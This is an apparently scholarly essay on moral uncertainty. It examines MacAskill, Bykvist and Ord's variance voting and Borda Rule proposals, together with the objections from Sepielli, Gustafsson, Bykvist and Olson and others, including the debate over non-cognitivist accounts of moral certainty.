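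The case does not show that the Borda Rule is better than other voting methods, though. In head-to-head contests, B would also beat A by 65% to 35% and C by 69% to 31%. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and the methods they rate most highly choose it whenever one exists. MacAskill rejects those methods because he requires that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the outcome worse by that theory's ranking. He cites Hervé Moulin's proof that every method guaranteed to choose a Condorcet winner violates the voting version of this condition.

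He gives the example of Jane, a military commander who has four ways of getting aid through enemy territory and some credence in each of five theories. One popular method selects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is D at first. Jane then hears new arguments for the fifth theory and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The method now selects B, although the fifth theory ranks D above B. Under the Borda Rule, the same increase in credence changes the choice from A, which the fifth theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

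Other scoring methods also meet this condition. To single out the Borda Rule, MacAskill adds another condition, from H. P. Young. It says that if a person thinks that, in every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. Someone divided equally between the ranking A, B, C and its reverse would then have no reason to prefer B, the compromise. A cautious person might still prefer B. MacAskill answers that someone who should be neutral about risk when averaging should be neutral here too. But he and his co-authors leave open whether risk neutrality is correct even for factual uncertainty, and if it isn't, this step of the argument fails.

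### Lockhart's rule and Sepielli's objections

The Borda Rule discards information about how much better one option is than another, even when theories provide it. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, one of which assigns A, B and C values of 10, 9 and 0, and the other 0, 90 and 100. B is close to the best option on both theories, but all three tie under the Borda Rule. Averaging the raw numbers would be no more principled, because the second theory's larger numbers reflect only a choice of unit.

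Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories rescales the theories so that their best available options all have the same value, and so do their worst. The second theory's values become 0, 9 and 10, and B wins with an average of 9, against 5 for each of the other options.

Sepielli criticized Lockhart's principle in a 2013 article that MacAskill and colleagues discuss at length. Four of the objections arise because Lockhart applies the principle separately to each choice. The principle rules out a decision mattering more on one theory than on another, and it changes the exchange rate between the same two theories from one decision to the next. Removing an option that would not have been chosen can change which of the others is chosen, and a person's choices can form a cycle across different situations. Sepielli also pointed out that on theories with no limit on value, such as total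 utilitarianism, there may be no best or worst option whose value could be set equal across theories.

But Sepielli wrote that "perhaps the most telling problem" was that the principle is arbitrary. It equalizes the best and worst values across theories, when it could instead equalize the best and the average. Sen had raised much the same question about a similar rule for combining people's preferences. Lockhart had compared the principle to counting every citizen's vote equally. Sepielli replied that people can be unfair to one another but not to a theory, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, the values assigned to its options should reflect that.

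### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that Lockhart's rule is not a plausible account of how theories really compare, and that Lockhart gives no good reason to prefer it to its rivals. But they think something like fairness still has a role where theories are incomparable. If there is no fact about which of two theories has more at stake, no choice of numbers can misrepresent the stakes, and the person needs a choice that favours neither theory. They call this requirement "equal say", meaning that a theory's influence across a wide range of decisions should depend only on the person's credence in it.

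They argue that Lockhart's rule fails this test when one theory puts almost every option at one extreme or the other. Their example applies the rule to all possible options rather than only the available ones. Sophie has credence 0.01 in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong, and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves ten billion lives and the worst forces ten billion people to live in agony. The rule gives both theories the same range, so a lie is as bad on the first view as causing all that agony is on the second. Under the rule, Sophie must therefore not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only one in a hundred million.

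Variance voting equalizes the spread of all of a theory's values instead of the distance between the two extremes. Let μ be the mean of the values a theory gives the options, and σ their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The rescaled value of option A is

CW*(A) = (CW(A) − μ) / σ

The person then chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total. Statisticians use the same formula, the z-score, to compare quantities in different units. If a theory assigns every option the same value, its standard deviation is zero and its original numbers stay unchanged.

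An invented example, which comes from none of these authors, shows how the two rules can disagree.

| Option | T1 (credence 0.38) | T2 (credence 0.62) | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3.8 | −0.50 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 6.9 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 6.2 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 3.1 | −0.38 |

Both theories already run from 0 to 10, so Lockhart's rule leaves the numbers alone and B wins. But T1 puts every option at one end or the other, which gives a standard deviation of 5, while T2 puts two options in the middle, which gives 3.54. Dividing by these figures shrinks the gaps on T1 more than those on T2, and C wins. (Without subtracting the means, the totals are 1.75 for C and 1.64 for B, and the difference between them is the same.)

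MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for using variance, both based on results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. One starts from a flat theory, on which all options are equally choiceworthy. A flat theory never affects a decision, so another theory's distance from the nearest flat one can measure how much say it has. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with the value of A on one axis and the value of B on the other, and the flat theories form the diagonal. A theory that values A at −4 and B at 1 lies about 3.5 from the diagonal, while one that values them at 3 and 4 lies about 0.7 from it. Giving theories equal say means moving them all to the same distance from the flat theories. With n options, this distance is √n times the standard deviation of the theory's values, so theories at equal distances have equal variances. (The book says that the distance equals the standard deviation,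 but the extra factor is the same for every theory and makes no difference.)

The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The stakes should count as well, since winning a decision about a million deaths matters much more to a utilitarian than winning one about a pinprick. The argument therefore starts with someone who doesn't yet know how her credence will be divided among theories. A theory's voting power is how much a tiny increase in her credence in it would improve her expected decision by that theory's standards. This depends on the numerical scale used to represent the theory. Cotton-Barratt proved that if the same rescaling must be used both to make decisions and to measure voting power, only giving the theories equal variance gives them equal voting power.

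Most people have credence in theories of several kinds at once. MacAskill at first wanted to combine them in stages, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord found that this could go wrong. Suppose a person has credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A over B over C, 2/9 in a second theory that values them at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a third theory, comparable with the second, that values them at 0, 10 and 20. The staged method merges the last two theories into one ranking with C at the top, which outvotes the ordinal theory by 5/9 to 4/9. But if she gave up the second theory entirely, A would win, even though that theory favours A.

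The later version works in a single step. It treats Borda scores as if they were values, gives equal variance to each ordinal theory, each incomparable theory and each group of comparable theories, and maximizes the expected total. In this case, A wins. The outcome is closer to Sepielli's rule than the voting language suggests, and MacAskill calls it "a sort of vindication" of maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

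### Whether variance is less arbitrary

Sepielli complained that nobody had given a good reason to equalize one feature of theories rather than another. MacAskill and colleagues have now given one, which seems to answer the complaint as he stated it. But their reason depends on further choices that are harder to justify.

In the thesis, MacAskill concedes that there is no decisive reason to measure the distance from a flat theory in a straight line. One could instead add up the differences along each axis (the taxicab distance), which would equalize the average distance from the median. In the invented example, B beats C if credence in T1 is above about 0.33 when ranges are equalized, 0.41 when variances are equalized, and 0.5 when taxicab distances are equalized. MacAskill uses the voting-power argument to decide in favour of variance. The book gives the geometric argument without this concession.

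The result can also depend on how a person counts her options. In an example from Graham Oddie, a bystander can let a runaway train kill five people (A), flick a switch so that it kills one (B), or push a large man in front of it (C). Given her credences, the Borda Rule scores B at 50 and A at 40. If she can flick the switch either left or right, with the same effect, B becomes two options and A wins 60 to 50. Variance voting has a similar problem, but Lockhart's rule does not, because duplicating an option leaves the best and worst values unchanged.

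MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. Splitting an option then splits its size, and the bystander should flick the switch in either case. But they do not settle what determines the sizes. The thesis lists candidates ranging from the volume of possible particle positions and velocities to the length of the shortest description of a world, but ultimately relies on an intuitive sense of size. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees with Marcus Pivato, who reviewed the book, that MacAskill and colleagues do not justify this measure, and calls it an ad hoc addition.

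In his thesis, MacAskill tentatively chose to measure how a theory's values vary over all possible options, because he was looking for a standard of appropriateness rather than a practical procedure, and because giving theories equal say makes most sense across the full range of decisions. In their book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively use only the available options. Nobody can work out how a theory's values vary over everything a person might do, but people do have a rough idea of the options in front of them.

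The book's choice is open to some of Sepielli's objections to Lockhart. In the invented example, D is no better than B on either theory, so its presence should not matter. But removing D lowers the standard deviation to 4.71 on T1 and raises it to 4.08 on T2, and B then beats C by 0.27 to 0.22. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports the same effect in simulated trolley problems. The paper adds a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people. Neither theory ever favours this action, but it raises the variance of utilitarianism more than that of deontology and so weakens utilitarianism's vote on the other options. In many situations this changes the decision from switching the trolley to doing nothing.

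MacAskill and colleagues reply that shifting exchange rates involve no contradiction, since variance voting is not meant to show how theories really compare. MacAskill defends letting the removal of an option change the result with the example of a manager choosing among three job applicants. The manager has credence 0.3 in the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 in B, C, A and 0.4 in C, A, B. C wins under the Borda Rule, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%. MacAskill thinks this is reasonable. While A is available, a majority prefers B to C, but majorities also prefer A to B and C to A, so the case for B is no stronger than the case for the others. Once A withdraws, no opposing majorities remain. This is a fair explanation of a deadlock, but it does not seem to cover D or the doomsday action, which no theory favours and which create no deadlock.

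### Plans that every theory ranks as worse

Gustafsson, who had defended My Favorite Theory with Torpman, now argues that it shares a serious fault with the Borda Rule and variance voting. Suppose a person has credence 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She doesn't know which theory it will be, and her options depend on the result.

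| Argument favours | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, each theory has one at the top and one at the bottom, so she should follow the more likely theory under the Borda Rule, equal ranges and equal variances alike. She will therefore go up whatever she reads. But if T1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of always going up is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1, against 4 for always going down. The figures for T2 are the same. Always going up is thus worse than always going down on both theories, and one can see this without comparing them. The connection between the argument and her options is artificial, but Gustafsson gives a longer version without it.

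*Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a related result for single choices. If credences can vary freely with context, certain methods of combining theories will sometimes override a ranking that every theory shares.

The book appeared before Gustafsson's article, but it addresses a related objection about value pumps, which are series of trades like Ursula's that seem acceptable one at a time but leave a person worse off. As Gustafsson reports, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite with approval Arif Ahmed's reply that people can regulate their own choices to avoid such traps. Gustafsson thinks a very simple form of reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats this reply. In the new argument, foresight would not be enough anyway, because the person has only one choice left by the time she acts. She could avoid the worse plan only by keeping to an earlier intention and ignoring what she has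 just learned, and Gustafsson doubts that a morally conscientious person would ignore moral evidence.

This objection is stronger against the book's version of variance voting than against the thesis's. If the person rescales her theories once, over all possible options, the exchange rate between them stays the same after she reads the argument, and Gustafsson accepts that maximizing expected value at a constant rate avoids the problem. He instead objects to that version because variance can be undefined on theories with no limit on value, and because the proposed remedy relies on the measure he considers unjustified.

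In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) uses the content of theories both to compare them and to decide how to combine them, whereas variance voting uses only the spread of the numbers each theory assigns to options. MacAskill and colleagues turn to variance only when theories cannot be compared, so they need it less if shared content makes more theories comparable.

Gustafsson's own conclusion is closer to Sepielli's original rule. He suspects that all exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but thinks the best approach might still be to choose some and use them consistently to maximize expected moral value.

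## Supporting arguments taken from Sepielli, and one account rejected

Gustafsson's objections concern which rule a morally uncertain person should follow. Other critics doubt there is any such rule, because they think what a person ought to do depends only on the facts and the true moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues answer these critics early in the book, and Sepielli mostly agrees with them on this point.

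### Caring about rightness as such

Brian Weatherson argued in 2014 that hedging requires a bad kind of motivation. Good people care about helping the needy and keeping promises. Someone who gives up meat only because eating it might be wrong seems to care about wrongness as such, which Weatherson regards as a fetish.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, rejects two premises of this argument, which Hedden also makes. He adds that the quality of a person's motives is not relevant, in the way the argument requires, to whether she should take moral probabilities into account. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite the paper for similar arguments made independently, so they agree with Sepielli here more than they borrow from him. They too begin by granting, for the sake of argument, that caring about rightness is a fault. People with this fault, they argue, can act more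 rationally or less so, just as people with immoral aims can.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord then deny that it is a fault to care about whether one's acts are right. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons and knows only that one moral theory permits pressing either, while another forbids pressing the second. A conscientious person would press the first, even though her only reason is the risk of doing wrong. In ordinary cases she would care about suffering and broken promises for their own sake, and also about whether her acts are right. Without that second concern, coming to see an act as wrong would give her no motive to change what she cares about.

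Weatherson concedes that there is nothing fetishistic about avoiding an act because it might be cowardly, and the reply he would find hardest to resist uses this concession. Suppose someone is sure that compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice. If she can do something compassionate or something macho, it would be unreasonable to risk the vice. MacAskill and colleagues credit Sepielli with making a similar point forcefully. This reply covers only some cases of moral uncertainty, though, since a person torn between average and total utilitarianism is not obviously at risk of cowardice or any other vice.

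Sepielli and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain the "should" of moral uncertainty in slightly different ways. In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance* (2012), Sepielli defines what a person subjectively ought to do as her best try at doing what is objectively valuable. He writes "valuable" rather than "best" because the best try at doing what is objectively best is the act most likely to be best, and he had already rejected choosing that act because doing so ignores the stakes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord appeal instead to the preferences of a conscientious person, which lets them criticize people who take grave moral risks without caring about the danger.

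MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have, and refer to Sepielli for an argument that they are the ones she ought to have. In the handbook chapter, Sepielli writes that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's heinous acts because he was very confident in his moral views. A drawback of staying neutral is that it doesn't rule out the view that actual credences count, on which the Nazi's acts could be appropriate in the book's sense.

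### Uncertainty about the rule itself

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and then unsure how to act given this second uncertainty. Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You …*, gives the example of Solomon, who must decide whether to jail a murderer called Norman. Punishing Norman would bring no future benefit. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a sufficient reason to jail him, though a weak one. He also thinks that if retribution is no reason at all, jailing Norman would be horribly wrong. Solomon reads in a book on moral uncertainty that he should hedge, which would mean freeing Norman. He thinks hedging is crazy, decides that it is rational to do whatever is most probably right, and jails Norman.

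The book's author could insist that Solomon acted irrationally, since a theory can be true whether or not he believes it. But rationality is supposed to be sensitive to a person's own perspective. Sepielli solves this by giving a separate verdict at each level, based on the probabilities of the norms one level below. Freeing Norman may be rational given Solomon's moral credences, while jailing him is rational given Solomon's beliefs about how to act on those credences. Sepielli suggests there may be no common measure for weighing these verdicts against each other. Solomon never experiences a conflict, because he can act on a rule he is certain of and needs to go up a level only if he is uncertain.

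MacAskill and colleagues offer what they call a "sketchy recipe". A person who is not uncertain about first-order morality should follow her first-order moral view. If she is uncertain about morality but not about how to handle moral uncertainty, she should follow her theory of how to handle it, and so on upward. They doubt that anyone needs infinitely many steps. Even if a person can be uncertain at any given level, it does not follow that she can be uncertain at all of them at once, and they find it tricky to say what uncertainty at the fourth level would mean. The recipe also applies to people who doubt it, but MacAskill and colleagues think this is true of every theory, since even the advice to handle moral uncertainty however you see fit applies to people who reject that advice.

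On its most natural reading, the recipe implies that Solomon should jail Norman, because he is sure of the rule that he should do what is most probably right. The recipe leaves no sense in which he should have hedged, whereas with Sepielli's levels one can say he was irrational in one way and rational in another.

In a note, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that the recipe has two faults. It gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level, and it requires people to act on a theory while less than fully certain that it is true, which is impossible. They leave both faults for others to fix and refer readers to Sepielli's 2014 paper for a fuller treatment.

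Sepielli's work suggests a partial remedy for each. On the first, he accepts that some people may have to take an unguided "leap of faith". But he thinks that rules at higher and higher levels will probably converge on the same act, or at least eliminate some acts, and a person needs to be certain only about what to do, not about why. On the second, he distinguishes conscious uncertainty from the kind people have about almost everything. A commuter would not stake her life on the bus leaving at 6:55, but she can plan her morning around it without thinking about whether it will. If "uncertain" in the recipe meant "consciously uncertain", a person could act on a rule she took for granted, even if she would not claim to be certain of it when asked.

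### Acts beyond duty

The book relies on Sepielli more directly in its discussion of supererogation, the idea that some acts are better than duty requires. The expected-value rule ranks options only by how choiceworthy they are, so it may seem to miss the difference between a duty and an act beyond duty. MacAskill and colleagues take their division of theories of supererogation into three types, and the references for each, from Sepielli's dissertation.

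Suppose a person may either keep a spare kidney or give it to a stranger, and giving it is supererogatory. On "Reasons Plus" accounts, giving is supererogatory because of something besides the strength of the reasons, such as the praise it deserves. On "Kinds of Reasons" accounts, the two options are equally choiceworthy overall, but giving is better with regard to other people's interests. Neither type of account is a problem for the rule, because neither changes the choiceworthiness of the options.

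"Strength of Reasons" accounts do cause a problem for the rule. On these accounts, there is more reason to give the kidney than to keep it, but not enough more to make giving a duty. MacAskill and colleagues don't find this view very plausible, and advise anyone who holds it to count giving as more choiceworthy. The rule can then be applied, but it makes giving the only appropriate option, even for someone certain that she may keep her kidney. They suggest that what is rationally permissible may differ from what is most appropriate, but don't develop the idea.

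### Certainty and importance

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree with Sepielli most sharply over non-cognitivism, which treats moral judgements as desires or similar attitudes. The expected-value rule needs both a person's confidence in a moral claim and the stakes if it is true. For example, someone may be almost certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value, and think it unlikely but possible that autonomy has great value. A belief can represent both confidence and stakes, because a person can hold it more or less confidently and its content can specify how much value something has. A desire seems to have only its strength, which cannot represent both certainty and importance.

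Michael Smith made this challenge in 2002, and James Lenman and Michael Ridge each replied the following year. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson rejected Lenman's answer and a later version of Ridge's in "Expressivism and Moral Certitude" (2009). On Lenman's account, as MacAskill and colleagues explain it, a person's certainty that lying is wrong consists in her confidence that a better-informed and cleverer version of herself would want her not to lie. But she could be sure of that and still doubt whether that other self's wishes are any guide to what is right.

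Ridge therefore added a second factor, the strength of her desire to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. But then she would become less certain of her moral views if she fell in love and some of her other desires grew stronger, which is absurd. If Ridge used the absolute strength of the desire instead, a bout of depression could destroy her moral certainty.

### Sepielli's answer

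Sepielli replied in 2012 with an idea that the philosopher Mark Schroeder had developed for a problem about meaning. The judgements that murder is wrong and that it is not wrong are inconsistent, but if the first is disapproval and the second is tolerance, it is not clear why these two attitudes toward murder conflict. Schroeder proposed that both judgements involve the same attitude, "being for", with different contents. On his account, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming for murder, and to think it not wrong is to be for not blaming for murder, so the contents are plainly inconsistent.

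In this structure, Sepielli represents certainty by how strongly a person is for blaming, and importance by how strong the blame is. Someone who is very sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for weakly blaming people for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for strongly blaming people for it.

Certainty also has a maximum, which desire seems to lack, since one can always imagine wanting something more. To set a maximum for "being for", Sepielli adapts the rule from probability theory that assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that some possible event will occur. On his account, being certain that an act either is or is not wrong consists in being for, to degree 1, either blaming or not blaming for it. This maximum applies to a single attitude and is separate from the rescaling of moral theories in variance voting.

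### What Bykvist and Olson reply

Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, raise four objections to Sepielli's account and then dispute the claim that being for has a maximum degree. The book repeats their arguments with few changes.

Bykvist and Olson point out that not every non-cognitive attitude clearly comes in degrees. Intentions can be more or less likely to survive a change of mind, but it is doubtful that one can intend something to degree 0.7. Sepielli gives no argument that being for is different. This objection seems the easiest to answer, because Schroeder describes being for as akin to desire, and desires do come in degrees. Bykvist and Olson also rely on the similarity between being for and ordinary preferences later in their paper.

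Comparisons between moral and non-moral certainty are harder for Sepielli to explain. People can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that maximizing happiness is right. But if only the first is a belief, it is unclear what the comparison means, even if both kinds of certainty are measured from 0 to 1. Sepielli could adopt Schroeder's suggestion that to believe something is to be for proceeding as if it were true. Bykvist and Olson reply that the other difficulties would then affect ordinary beliefs too, and that expressivists would lose the contrast between belief and desire that motivated their view. A defender might instead match the two scales by their effects on choice, for example by asking what a person would risk on each judgement. The defender would then have to explain why such different states should have matching effects.

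The objection from motivation is that depression tends to weaken motivating attitudes. A listless person may become less strongly for praising charity work without becoming any less sure that it is right. Bykvist and Olson think Sepielli's account does worse here than Lenman's or Ridge's, but the ceiling may answer the objection. Suppose someone is for blaming for theft to degree 0.8 and for not blaming for it to degree 0.2, and that degrees of being for add up as probabilities do. If listlessness halves the force of both attitudes, the split is still 0.8 to 0.2. But then the degree no longer measures how strongly the person is motivated, which makes being for look more like belief.

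The last of the four concerns reasons of the wrong kind. A demon might threaten to torture a man's family unless he is for blaming people who break promises. The man would have an excellent reason to adopt the attitude, but no reason to be more certain that breaking promises is wrong. One could answer that people cannot adopt this attitude for a reward, just as they cannot believe things for a reward, but that does not help with Bykvist and Olson's other example. In it, a utilitarian is certain that murder is wrong but is not for blaming murderers, because she thinks blame reduces happiness. Sepielli could replace blame with some other response, but the replacement would have to come in degrees and not be open to the same kind of example.

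Bykvist and Olson have a more fundamental objection to the ceiling. Being for is supposed to motivate people, but nobody can be motivated to "blame or not blame", since whatever they do is one or the other. The account also implies that a person who is for blaming to degree 0.8 is more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson compare this to preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy. On a standard principle about preferences, "X or not X" cannot rank above both X and not X. In this example, the degree of being for "blaming or not blaming" should be between 0.2 and 0.8, but Sepielli sets it at 1.

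The conflict would arise for any attitude with the structure of probability, because "X or not X" is always at least as probable as X. Sepielli's best answer is probably that being more strongly for one thing than another does not mean preferring it. Bykvist and Olson anticipate this answer. They ask how the two differ in a way that explains why the ranking is not absurd, given that being for something is still a motivating state. Without such an explanation, Sepielli's account meets the formal requirements for certainty but does not identify a recognizable desire-like attitude that satisfies them.

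The wider dispute has continued. In *Normative Certitude for Expressivists*, Ridge (2018) tried a new approach, on which expressivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certainty. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* argues that this approach faces severe difficulties of its own. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2022) proposes that moral doubt consists of holding conflicting attitudes towards the same thing.

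MacAskill and colleagues take it as obvious that people are uncertain about morality, so if non-cognitivism could not explain this uncertainty, they would count that against non-cognitivism rather than against moral uncertainty. They do not claim to have shown that non-cognitivism cannot succeed. In his thesis, MacAskill avoids the issue by starting from credences in moral theories, which treats moral judgements as beliefs. Given that assumption, the decision rules do not depend on how the dispute is resolved.
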